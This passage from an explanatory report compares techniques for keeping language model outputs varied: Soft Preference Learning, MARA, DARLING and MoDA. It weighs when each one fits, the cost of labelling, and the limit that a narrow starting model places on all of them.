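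Soft Preference Learning is the smallest change for a developer who already trains on preferences, since it adds one coefficient to DPO. It suits cases where training exaggerates a modest majority, such as questions of opinion with a few short answers. MARA suits tasks with a clear standard for a good answer and little scope for rewording. Jokes and stories can each be worded in many ways, so probabilities are a poor guide to how many kinds of answer there are. For these tasks, the results for DARLING favour a classifier that groups answers by meaning, though the classifier has to compare all 28 pairs in each group of eight responses. MoDA is attractive mainly for its switch when one model has to give both dependable single answers and varied sets of answers.

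All of the training methods reinforce unusual answers that appear among the model's samples, so they can do little if the starting model already gives a very narrow range of answers. *Forty Shades of Blue* acknowledges that the original model limits the variety MoDA can produce. When supervised fine-tuning caused the loss of variety, adding examples from more sources is likely to help more than any of these rewards.

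DARLING needed only about 1,000 labelled pairs, which makes it affordable to collect human judgements of difference for a new kind of output. But its labels record only whether two answers are the same, so a joke that differs slightly from the others gets the same reward as a completely new kind of joke. Similarity judgements like those Ding and colleagues use could give larger rewards for larger differences, but none of the methods in the table uses them.
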